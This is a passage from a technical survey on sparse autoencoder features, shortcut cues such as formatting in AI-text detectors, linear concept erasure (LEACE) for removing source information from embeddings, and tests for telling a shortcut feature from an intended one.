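Individual latents that detect AI-written text can fail badly on a new source. Kuznetsov and colleagues found two that worked across many subjects and recent models but did worse than guessing on text from the older models Flan and T0. Dugan and colleagues tested detectors on reviews of scientific papers, allowing false alarms on 5% of human reviews. A detector built on a model fine-tuned with Llama's reviews caught all of Llama's reviews but only 62.7% of GPT-4o's and 30% of another model's. A detector using latents from the original model, with adapted SAEs, caught 99.6% of GPT-4o's reviews after the same training.

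The review detectors relied heavily on layout. One latent responded to double colons after bold headings and was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another responded to opening square brackets and was active in 22,541 reviews by Llama and 7 by people. A third responded to a closing bracket followed by a full stop and was active in 45,779 reviews by people and 30 by machines.

Whether these latents are shortcuts depends on the detector's purpose. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit is legitimate evidence if a model shows it consistently in different contexts. A teacher checking whether a machine wrote an essay may accept that evidence, but a researcher studying how models construct arguments would have to exclude it, along with any trace left by whoever assembled the data.

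### Evidence for abstract latents

The best evidence that latents can follow content comes from cases where the wording changes completely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found many latents that responded to the same concept in several languages. Although the SAE was trained only on text, one latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, which no particular string of letters can explain. Other latents responded both to insecure code and to general discussion of security flaws.

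Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating examples for each of four latents, including the one for the bridge. Strongly activating examples all fitted the descriptions well, while weak activity was less specific. They had picked these four latents because they were easy to describe, so the result does not show how common such latents are. They also found it harder to measure how often a latent misses text that fits its description. Even in GPT-2 small, a much simpler model, Dooms and Wilhelm found a minority of layer 8 latents that responded to none of 212,000 common short sequences. These latents seemed to follow meaning more closely.

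A latent may also affect what the model writes. Steering tests this by adding the latent's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Kuznetsov and colleagues strengthened a latent that was active on advice such as "You should". When completing a sentence about the first person to walk on the Moon, the model then wrote of "an international organization that you should contact". The latent clearly affected the output, and the effect matched the texts that activated it.

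Steering does not always lead to the correct label for a latent. GPT-4o compared steered texts and suggested that the advice latent might control formality. It linked another latent to abstract reasoning, but the texts that activated that latent most strongly were scientific documents whose formulas had disappeared during processing. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a latent for "wait" could make a model write the word and then check its answer, even if the latent represented only the word. When they strengthened three of their reasoning candidates in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They describe the effects as minimal or harmful, but a loss of up to 24 percentage points is not minimal. The drop could mean that the latents matter for reasoning, or only that strengthening them so much disrupts the model.

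Editing the text according to a latent's description tests the name more directly. Dugan and colleagues had a language model remove one described feature at a time from a document, then compared the resulting change in the detector's verdict with the change from switching off the latent. The rank correlation between the two changes was 0.69 to 0.81 for paper reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for general text, partly because a rewrite can rarely remove things like full stops. Agreement was closer for latents with better description scores. The named features did affect the detector's verdict, but many were as narrow as "the word thorough".

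## Trials of removing source information from embeddings

A political scientist might want to cluster summaries of US congressional bills and senators' tweets by subject. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) embedded 5,000 texts from each source and grouped them into 25 clusters. Some clusters were mostly bills and others mostly tweets. After the researchers removed source information from the embeddings, the clusters mixed the two sources more evenly, and texts sampled from the same cluster still shared a subject, such as immigration. The paper shows only four clusters, picked at random, and its measurements come from other collections of texts.

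This separation may come partly from filling each training batch from one source, a practice meant to prevent shortcuts. Fan and colleagues point out that different sources may then occupy different regions of the embedding space, especially if the model rarely sees matching texts from two sources.

### How linear erasure works

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, developed the method that Fan and colleagues used, least-squares concept erasure. It needs an embedding x and a source label for each document, here 1 for a tweet and 0 for a bill. The first step is to calculate the covariance between the label and every number in the embedding. If q is the share of tweets, the result is the vector

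c = q(1 − q) · (mean embedding of tweets − mean embedding of bills).

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when both sources have the same mean embedding.

Many changes to the embeddings would achieve this, including replacing them all with one vector. LEACE considers affine changes, which multiply each embedding by a matrix and add a constant, and chooses the one with the smallest average squared change. For two sources it is

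r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where m is the mean of all embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix. The fraction estimates how tweet-like a document is, and the formula moves the document back along c in proportion.

In an invented example, each embedding has two numbers, x₁ = t and x₂ = t + 3s. The topic t is 1 for immigration and −1 for taxes, and the source s is 1 for tweets and −1 for bills. All four combinations of topic and source are equally common.

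| Document | Original | Second number set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet about immigration | (1, 4) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Tweet about taxes | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Bill about immigration | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Bill about taxes | (−1, −4) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

In the original embeddings, the tweet about immigration is 2.8 away from the tweet about taxes and 6 away from the bill about immigration, so a clustering method would group the documents by source. LEACE corrects this in three steps:

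1. It rewrites each embedding in numbers that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. In this case x₁ and (x₂ − x₁)/3 will do, and they equal t and s.
2. It deletes the part that covaries with the source, which is s.
3. It reverses the first step, which gives (t, t).

The two texts about immigration now have the same embedding, and the subjects are still 2.8 apart. Setting the second number to zero would also remove the source information. However, it would reduce the distance between the subjects to 2 and raise the average squared change from 9 to 10.

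After erasure, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the fitted data. A linear probe gives each document a score w · x + b. Because the sources now have the same mean embedding, they also have the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so the loss at an average score is never higher than the average loss over the individual scores. Replacing every tweet's score with the tweets' average, and every bill's score with the bills' average, therefore cannot increase the loss. Since the two averages are equal, this replacement is a constant guess, and it does at least as well as the probe. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that the means must be equal if no linear probe can beat a constant guess.

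This guarantee does not extend to new documents, whose means will differ slightly. Researchers usually measure how much source information remains with a probe's AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random document from one source above a random document from another. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a fully trained linear probe must score exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, so testing on that data provides no evidence about new data.

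### Gains with source labels

Fan and colleagues tested ten embedding models with 23 million to 560 million parameters. They clustered policy texts from three sources (newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders) and measured the clusters' purity by subject. In the other collections, they searched for a document's counterpart, such as another summary of the same court case. Recall at 1 is the share of searches in which the counterpart ranked first. The table shows results for two of the models before and after erasure.

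| Collection | Erased label | Measure | Multilingual E5-base | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy texts, three sources | Source | Purity | 0.212 → 0.346 | 0.269 → 0.411 |
| US Supreme Court summaries, Oyez and Wikipedia | Source | Recall at 1 | 0.371 → 0.737 | 0.623 → 0.747 |
| Swiss court summaries, German and French | Language | Recall at 1 | 0.178 → 0.748 | 0.008 → 0.030 |
| News articles, English and other languages | Language | Recall at 1 | 0.466 → 0.601 | 0.150 → 0.277 |

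All ten models improved on all of these collections, except where a score was already perfect. The size of the gain depended on what the model had learned. E5-base represents the meaning of both German and French texts, so removing the difference between the languages let it match texts in one language to texts in the other. MiniLM is not multilingual, and erasure could not add meaning that its embeddings lacked.

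Erasing outlet information from embeddings did not improve search on pairs of English news articles from dozens of outlets. Many outlets had only a handful of articles, too few for a reliable mean. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which erasing language information gave mixed results on multilingual search, which uses a short query to find a long document.

They also tested whether erasers fitted on policy texts or court summaries harmed performance on five unrelated legal search tasks. Scores changed by less than 0.01, apart from one gain of 0.02.

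### Erasure without source labels

Many collections lack reliable records of where their documents came from. Kiepura, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, compared three ways to find and remove the source using only the embeddings:

- First component: remove the first principal component.
- Clustering: group the embeddings with k-means and give LEACE the clusters as if they were source labels. The number of clusters is the one that makes them most compact and distinct.
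- SAE directions: train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, pick the 32 latents whose activity is most informative about the k-means clusters, and have LEACE erase each document's position along their directions.

The trials used six corpora, and each eraser was fitted on one part of a corpus and tested on the rest. The table gives results for E5-small, a smaller relative of E5-base. The first number in each cell is leakage, the AUC of a linear probe for the source or language. The second is usefulness, measured by purity for the policy texts and by recall at 10 (the share of searches with the counterpart among the first ten results) for the others.

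| Corpus | Untreated | First component | Clustering | SAE directions | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, 3 languages | 0.999 / 0.492 | 0.906 / 0.897 | 0.577 / 0.969 | 0.615 / 0.916 | 0.577 / 0.969 |
| Swiss laws, 3 languages | 1.000 / 0.784 | 0.911 / 0.950 | 0.644 / 0.981 | 0.672 / 0.938 | 0.644 / 0.981 |
| Supreme Court summaries, 3 sources | 0.999 / 0.626 | 0.882 / 0.721 | 0.699 / 0.787 | 0.727 / 0.770 | 0.615 / 0.800 |
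| News articles, 4 languages | 1.000 / 0.597 | 0.927 / 0.811 | 0.797 / 0.814 | 0.699 / 0.811 | 0.649 / 0.877 |
| Policy texts, 3 sources | 1.000 / 0.242 | 0.892 / 0.318 | 0.879 / 0.320 | 0.713 / 0.263 | 0.658 / 0.352 |
| Bills and tweets | 1.000 / – | 0.678 / – | 0.612 / – | 0.653 / – | 0.609 / – |

All three methods made the embeddings more useful wherever Kiepura and colleagues could measure usefulness. On the Swiss court summaries, clustering did as well as the true labels because the clusters matched the languages, so LEACE received essentially the same labels and computed the same transformation. Clustering also nearly matched the true labels on bills and tweets, but that corpus has no subject labels to show whether the embeddings became more useful.

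On the Supreme Court summaries, clustering left more leakage than the true labels did (0.699 against 0.615), although retrieval was similar (0.787 against 0.800). Leakage also varied much more across five runs with clustering, with a standard deviation of 0.085 compared with 0.004 for the true labels.

### Two causes of failure

According to Kiepura and colleagues, an eraser may leave the source readable because it removes too few directions or because it targets something other than the source.

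Removing only the first principal component from the embeddings of the Swiss court summaries left some language information behind. The mean embeddings of the three languages form a triangle, so they differ along two directions, and a probe can still separate some of the languages after one direction is removed. Removing the second component as well lowered leakage from 0.906 to 0.634 and raised recall from 0.897 to 0.968, almost as high as with the true labels.

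In a test with Supreme Court summaries from only two sources, Oyez and LexisNexis, the method correctly chose two clusters for both E5-small and MiniLM. E5-small's clusters largely matched the sources, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match). MiniLM's clusters had an index near zero, and erasing with them left leakage 0.34 higher than erasing with the true source labels. They may have followed the content of the cases, in which case erasing them would remove content and leave the source information in place.

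The choice of embedding model matters a great deal. Of the ten models, only the three from the E5 family formed clusters that matched the two sources, Oyez and LexisNexis. With the other seven, clustering lowered leakage by at most 0.002. But on German and French court summaries, the clusters matched the languages almost perfectly with every model. A user without labels cannot directly check whether clusters match the sources or languages, and Kiepura and colleagues leave open how to choose a method in that case.

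The SAE method often left less leakage than the simpler methods on difficult corpora, but this does not show that its latents captured the source. It changed 32 directions, while the first-component method changed one. Random latents did almost as well as the selected ones, leaving leakage of 0.630 rather than 0.616 on the Swiss court summaries. Using the true labels to choose latents lowered leakage by at most 0.005. Removing 22 or 23 principal components, which changed the embeddings about as much as the SAE method did, left leakage of 0.600 but lowered recall to 0.882, compared with about 0.914 for the SAE method.

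Projecting the latents' directions out of the embeddings was also not enough by itself. Leakage stayed at 0.998 because other directions that correlate with them still revealed the language. LEACE worked better because it removes the correlated part too.

Broad changes to the embeddings worsened search on unrelated texts. On the five legal search tasks that Fan and colleagues had used, the SAE erasers lowered the average ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.007 to 0.020. Erasers that changed only a few directions generally had little effect. Fan and colleagues had reported that removing the first principal component lowered MiniLM's score on questions about consumer contracts much more, from 0.656 to 0.018. One direction out of 384 is unlikely to hold nearly everything a search needs, so that drop may reflect how they applied the transformation to new texts.

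### Why search can improve while the source stays readable

LEACE with the true labels made it hard for a linear probe to identify the language of the Swiss court summaries, but a small neural network still identified it with an AUC of 0.923. The network's AUC for identifying the Supreme Court sources was 0.880. The same erasure had raised recall from 0.492 to 0.969 for the Swiss summaries and from 0.626 to 0.800 for the Supreme Court sources.

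A short calculation shows how both can be true. Search engines often compare embeddings by their dot product or a scaled version of it. If two documents are drawn independently, the average of their dot product is the dot product of their sources' means. On average, pairs from the same source therefore have an advantage over mixed pairs of

½ ‖mean of source A − mean of source B‖².

In the example with tweets and bills, the means are (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the advantage is 18. LEACE makes the means equal, which reduces the advantage to zero.

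A neural network can use differences between sources that don't affect their means. Suppose each embedding also contains a third number, which is randomly 0.1 or −0.1 in tweets and randomly 0.2 or −0.2 in bills. Its mean is zero for both sources, so LEACE doesn't change it. A nonlinear probe can identify the source perfectly from the size of this number. The number changes a dot product by at most 0.04, so it would hardly affect a search, but a neural network trained on the embeddings could still use it as a shortcut.

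Leakage and usefulness need to be measured separately, because lower leakage does not guarantee better search or clustering. On the policy texts, removing SAE directions left much less linear leakage than removing the first component (0.713 against 0.892), but purity was also lower (0.263 against 0.318). On the Swiss court summaries, a neural network detected the language less well after the SAE method than after correction with the true labels (AUC 0.838 against 0.923), but the SAE method also had lower recall. The adversarial correction for image encoders left compression partly detectable but much less disruptive.

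### When source and subject are correlated

The corpora in these trials were well suited to erasure. Every Swiss decision appeared in all three languages, so language was not correlated with subject. For the policy texts, Kiepura and colleagues took at most 64 documents per subject from each source. They did not study how correlation between source and content affects the results. In many real collections the two are strongly correlated, for example when a few prolific members write most of the posts about atheism.

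Fan and colleagues' similarity formula treats source and content as uncorrelated. They acknowledge that when the two depend on each other, erasure may also distort the content. In the earlier example, if the numbers of tweets and bills stay equal but 80% of the tweets and only 20% of the bills are about immigration, the first number, which represents only the subject, also covaries with the source. LEACE then turns both numbers into t − 0.6s.

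| Document | Share of collection | Each number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet about immigration | 40% | 0.4 |
| Tweet about taxes | 10% | −1.6 |
| Bill about immigration | 10% | 1.6 |
| Bill about taxes | 40% | −0.4 |

The means of the two sources are now equal, as intended. But the two most common kinds of document, tweets about immigration and bills about taxes, now differ by only 0.8 in the first number, down from 2. Real embeddings contain noise, so the smaller gap would cause many more confusions between the subjects. If every tweet were about immigration and every bill about taxes, LEACE would give all documents the same embedding.

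Some information about the source also remains. Among texts about immigration, a value of 0.4 always means a tweet and 1.6 always means a bill. He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when subject and source each have two values and are associated. If linear probes can detect the subject but not the source across the whole collection, the source must remain linearly detectable among documents on at least one of the subjects.

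The researchers measured how much information about content was lost with the source information, using embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from an encoder trained on X-rays without labels. They erased the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, and tested whether a linear classifier could still detect the collapsed lung itself. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE erased the tube information, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Part of the original score may have come from using the tube as a shortcut, but that cannot explain the whole drop, because the AUC still fell from 0.886 to 0.808 when the researchers compared only images without a tube.

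A neural network's score fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the lung was still in the embeddings, but linear classifiers could no longer use it well. Search and clustering by distance might have a similar problem, though He and colleagues did not test them.

Erasing information from embeddings can also have little effect on accuracy. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of short biographies, in which some professions have many more women than others. A linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The average gap between how often it recognised a profession for men and for women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

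He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes the covariance with the source separately within each subject, so it can leave the part that arises because source and subject are correlated. In the correlated example, it gives (t, 2.8t), which keeps the two subjects fully separate. On the X-rays, it kept the linear classifier's AUC at 0.865. Among images with the same diagnosis, the tube was about as easy to detect as after ordinary LEACE, with AUCs of 0.767 and 0.771 for the better of a linear and a nonlinear probe.

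They also tried 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones. The new version reduced the loss mainly in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, and had no advantage in the most weakly associated third. Fitting it requires both source and subject labels, but people who use unsupervised models to discover subjects usually have no subject labels.

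## Tests that separate a shortcut from the intended feature

Before removing a shortcut, an analyst has to establish that a feature relies on one. Suppose a model trained on newsgroup posts has learned a feature that is active on 39% of 500 atheism posts and 8.4% of 500 space posts, and an analyst names it "atheism". One author, K, wrote 200 of the atheism posts and 20 of the space posts. This example and its test results below are invented.

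### Splitting the posts by author

The cheapest test is to count again, separately for K and for everyone else.

| Author | Active on atheism posts | Active on space posts |
|---|---|---|
| K | 180 of 200 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Others | 15 of 300 (5%) | 24 of 480 (5%) |
| All | 195 of 500 (39%) | 42 of 500 (8.4%) |

The feature is active equally often on both subjects, both for K and for the other authors, so it follows K. A feature that followed atheism would be active more often on atheism posts in both rows. The overall gap of 30.6 percentage points arises only because K wrote 40% of one group and 4% of the other: (0.40 − 0.04) × (90 − 5) = 30.6. K also wrote 198 of the 237 posts on which the feature is active, so the feature's author entropy would be low.

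The split does not show which property of K's posts activates the feature. It could be the signature, but it could also be a favourite phrase. K may also mention the origin of life in both groups, in which case the feature would be detecting content. The figure for K's space posts is based on only 20 posts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The comparison would be impossible if K had never written about space.

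Splitting by an unsuitable variable can cause the opposite error. Among posts that contain the word "god", even a true atheism feature might differ little between the two groups, because the split has removed most of the difference in content.

### Removing the suspected cue

To find out which part of K's posts activates the feature, the analyst removes K's signature and other people's quotations of K, both of which contain K's name, and reruns the same model on the edited posts. If the feature is then active on only 5% of K's posts, it depended on the removed text. The quotations may also explain some of the activity on other people's posts. If 30 of those 39 active posts quote K, and the feature is inactive on all 30 after the edit, quotations of K caused most of the apparent background rate.

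If the feature stays active on 90% of K's posts after the analyst deletes the signature, the analyst might wrongly conclude that the signature is irrelevant. K might also begin every post with "K here", and either cue might be enough to activate the feature. Removing only one would then change nothing, so the analyst has to remove the cues separately and together. A drop in activity can also mislead, because deleting a four-line signature shortens the post. Deleting four other lines from the same posts would show whether length matters.

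Retraining the model on the cleaned posts would not test the original feature, because the new model would have different features. One of them might follow K through some other trace, as happened with topic models of the filtered newsgroups.

### Inserting the cue elsewhere

The reverse edit adds K's signature to the 780 posts by other people. Three clear outcomes are possible.

| Active on atheism posts | Active on space posts | Interpretation |
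|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | The signature is enough, whatever the subject |
| 90% | 5% | The signature works only together with atheism |
| 5% | 5% | The signature alone is not enough |

A rise does not prove that the feature recognises K, since any unfamiliar signature might activate it. Adding another member's signature to the same posts would test this. Insertion also shows what can activate a feature, but not what usually does. K's signature might be enough by itself even though K's posts would activate the feature without it. The experiments that inserted tokens into web text have the same limit. Both removal and insertion are needed to show that the signature is sufficient and, for K's posts, necessary.

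### Searching for cues automatically

Both edits require the analyst to have a cue in mind. BiLRP can suggest cues in images, and Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK automates the search for them in text. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels, proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, a rule might check whether two sentences share more than half their words.

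On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, removing duplicates and faulty code reduced 625 proposed rules to 172. Each remaining rule then had to be statistically linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another. The ten highest-scoring rules became the cues in the rewriting test described earlier.

For sentiment, the search found rules in two collections of film reviews, such as whether a review contains "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible". Thirteen rules had enough examples to test, and BERT depended on none of them. Rewriting the reviews changed its predictions by an average of 0.67 percentage points in one collection and 0.26 in the other. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment itself and are therefore content.

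The experiment shows that BERT does not need these particular words, but BERT may still do little more than add up positive and negative words. A rewrite that preserves the sentiment must express it in other words, and a long review already contains many other words that express it. The result also comes from a single training run.

Small samples can hide a dependence too. The MNLI rule most strongly linked to its label matches sentence pairs with a word like "always" in one sentence and a word like "never" in the other. The test did not detect that BERT depended on this rule, but it used only 27 distinct examples. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability of the label by 7.4 percentage points, a larger drop than for two of the rules that BERT did depend on. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect that size. They still consider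 the result consistent with no dependence, but it is better described as unresolved.

UNMASK tests supervised classifiers, but an analyst could adapt its search to an unsupervised feature by using "active" and "inactive" as the labels. The search would still miss any cue that cannot be written as a rule. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples of such cues, so the search would miss K's way of arguing, although it could find K's telephone number.

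### Holding out whole authors

Testing the model on new authors can expose dependence on K's way of arguing without anyone having to describe it. The usual test on randomly held-out posts would not help, because K would have written about 40% of the atheism posts in both the training and test sets, and the gap of about 30 points would reappear. The analyst has to set aside whole authors, remove any replies that quote the training authors, and retrain the model.

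If the resulting feature separates the groups among the training authors but is active on 5% of the new authors' posts in each group, it does not carry over. If it is active on 35% of the new authors' atheism posts and 6% of their space posts, it cannot be relying on K's identity. It may still rely on a cue the authors share, such as a standard notice that members of the atheism group paste into their posts.

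Failure on new authors does not prove that the feature follows an artefact either, because those authors may discuss the same subject in different words. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which one SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the sentences were translated into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent followed the intended content but was active only on the English phrase.

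The test also needs many authors, because 500 posts by five people are closer to a sample of five than a sample of 500 when we judge how a feature behaves on new people.

### Comparing with random features

A feature that learned nothing might also produce a gap of 30.6 points. To check, the analyst can draw 1,000 random directions in the model's embedding and set a threshold for each so that it is active on 237 posts. If 200 of them separate the groups as well as the learned feature does, the gap is weak evidence that training found more than a random direction would. If only two do, the feature is unusual, but it may still track K. A strong signature could also make many random directions separate the groups, because it shifts K's embeddings along most of them.

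Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison for whole SAEs. In their controls, the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights, or the decoder's directions could move only a limited distance from them. The controls scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs on three standard measures:

- how well descriptions predicted a latent's activity (0.87 against 0.90)
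- how closely individual latents matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72)
- how precisely changes to latents altered the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

These controls were only partly random, because each had some trained parts. In the limited-movement version, every direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to add a sizeable learned component, so that version's high scores may partly reflect training.

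Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, as the calculation for a single cue would suggest. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well while missing most of the rare content.

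A control at the other extreme is also useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes tests on artificial data. The models tested include SAEs with random weights, an SAE with shuffled decoder directions, and an "oracle" that uses the true features. For the newsgroup posts, an analyst could write one feature that activates on the words "atheist" and "atheism", and another that activates on K's telephone number. If a test can't distinguish these two features, its result for the learned feature is weak evidence.

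### Ruling out luck

An analyst who examines thousands of latents will find some that differ between two groups by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the share of such false discoveries. The method gives each latent an artificial double, which imitates the latent's correlations with the others but is generated without the labels. A regression then predicts the label from the latents and their doubles together. Each latent receives the score

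W = |β| − |β̃|,

where β is the latent's weight in the regression and β̃ is its double's weight. If a latent adds no information about the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

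[1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t] / [number of latents with W ≥ t] ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents at one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, using sentences from film reviews. It kept 129 latents as linked to sentiment. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal. That does not follow, because a regression may give no weight to a latent that duplicates another. The 10% limit also holds only if the doubles accurately imitate the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar drew the doubles from a bell curve, but latents are often exactly zero and never negative.

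The feature that follows K would probably pass such a test. The gap between the two groups is more than 11 times its standard error, so chance does not explain it, and the feature does help predict which group a post comes from. Adding "written by K" to the regression would expose the shortcut, because the feature provides no further information about the group once the author is known. Enkhbayar likewise cautions that the selected latents are associated with the label but need not be causally important.

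### Auditing data sets with SAEs

Analysts can also use an SAE to look for artefacts in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, including distinguishing human text from ChatGPT text. One SAE latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, and it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then checked the last token of each text and found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts more often ended in a space.

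Another latent revealed faulty labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It was active on ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences.

Logistic regression, a simpler method, found the same faults. Kantamneni and colleagues trained one directly on the language model's activations for the ChatGPT task, then ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences in CoLA, although the single latent agreed much better with the corrected labels on those sentences. Language models produced the corrections, so some of this agreement may reflect grammatical judgements that language models share, whether or not they are correct.

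Peng and colleagues argue that such comparisons underrate SAEs. Other methods often do better when researchers can specify a concept in advance, but an SAE can list concepts that nobody thought to specify. The punctuation example supports this only partly, because logistic regression also found the cue without anyone specifying it. But logistic regression gives only one direction to interpret, whereas an SAE can separate several cues.

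In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to search for unknown preferences in seven data sets in which someone had chosen the better of two responses. They trained a small SAE for each data set on the difference between the two responses' embeddings, then estimated how strongly each latent predicted the choice, controlling for response length.

On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In another data set, Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists was associated with a win rate 48 points lower. Emoji were part of a broader feature, an informal tone with jokes and exclamations, which Arena users preferred and annotators in the PRISM data set disliked. The study did not measure the effect of emoji separately.

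Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations. Stronger language models may simply use more headings and lists, just as K wrote more about atheism. Comparing responses within each pair of models would help separate formatting from model quality, in the same way as splitting the posts by author.

They also compared their features with annotators' own explanations. The explanation matched at least one of the four active latents in 60.4% of cases, and at least one of four randomly chosen inactive latents in 33.3%. More than half of the apparent success could therefore have come from chance matches.

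Changing the votes gives stronger evidence that such patterns affect models. Arena users tended to vote against responses that refused harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a reward model, which learns to predict which response people prefer. Reversing the votes raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and left its other scores about the same.

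### Why a readable cue may go unused

A probe may detect a cue that a model does not use. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) therefore tested whether image classifiers that had been treated to reduce their reliance on shortcuts could still act on a cue that a probe could detect. In one task, the classifiers had to tell small dogs from big ones, and most small dogs in the training photographs were indoors while most big dogs were outdoors.

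Let h be the network's internal activity for a photograph, μ the average for dogs of that size, and u a direction of length 1 that separates indoor from outdoor photographs within that size. The test replaces h with

h + 2 · [u · (h − μ)] · u,

which triples the photograph's deviation from the average along u. It then passes the result to the classifier's unchanged final layer. If v is the difference between that layer's weights for "big" and "small", the difference between the two scores changes by

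2 · [u · (h − μ)] · (v · u).

If v · u is zero, the final layer does not use that direction, so even tripling the deviation does not change the prediction. This is true no matter how clearly a probe can read the setting from that direction.

A probe detected the setting with 95.1% accuracy in the untreated network and 95.2% on average after seven treatments. The treatments had left the cue readable, but the restoration test gave very different results. Lu and Ji measured accuracy on whichever combination of dog size and setting the classifier handled worst. In the test, this accuracy fell by 10.8 to 11.4 percentage points for three methods designed to make classifiers more robust, and by 21.0 to 45.8 points for four methods adapted from machine unlearning, which tries to remove something a model has learned. Using random directions in the test had almost no effect.

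The size of the drop depends on how the researchers choose u. By default, they remove half of the part of u that also separates the classes. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces and the cue was gender, removing all of that part reduced the average drop from 32.2 points to 1.9. Much of the drop may therefore come from pushing photographs directly towards the wrong class. But that cannot be the full explanation, because shifting photographs along the class direction added only 1.5 points of the errors expected from the shortcut, compared with 17.6 for the default test.

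Tripling a deviation may also produce activity that ordinary photographs never cause. A large drop shows that the classifier could use the shortcut, but not that it currently does. Lu and Ji add that even when the drop is small, other methods might still bring the shortcut back.

### Which test to run first

The table orders the tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive for someone who already has the model and the posts.

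| Test | What it requires | What a clear result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Split by author | Author names | Authorship accounts for the link with the subject |
| Knockoffs | Group labels and a regression | The link is unlikely to be luck |
| Random and hand-written features | Extra calculations, no training | The link is unusual, and the tests can recognise known cases |
| Removal and insertion | Edited posts and further runs of the model | The feature depends on a particular cue |
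| Automatic search and rewriting | Two language models, at just under $10 for UNMASK's run on MNLI | The feature depends on a cue that nobody had suspected |
| Held-out authors | Many authors and a newly trained model | The feature works on new people |

This order excludes the restoration test because that test applies to a classifier built on a representation. The test takes little compute, but it needs labels for both the class and the cue.

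Tests that take more work do not always give stronger evidence. Combining removal and insertion of a cue gives the strongest evidence that a feature depends on it. Testing on held-out authors gives the strongest evidence about whether the feature will work elsewhere. A probe takes little work but gives the weakest evidence that the model uses a cue, and knockoffs cannot separate content from an artefact correlated with it.

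Splitting the posts by author is enough to reject the name "atheism" for the feature that follows K. Editing the posts becomes worthwhile if the analyst wants to repair the model, because it can test whether the feature depends on K's signature or K's prose. Deleting signatures would help only if the feature depends on the signature and not on the prose.
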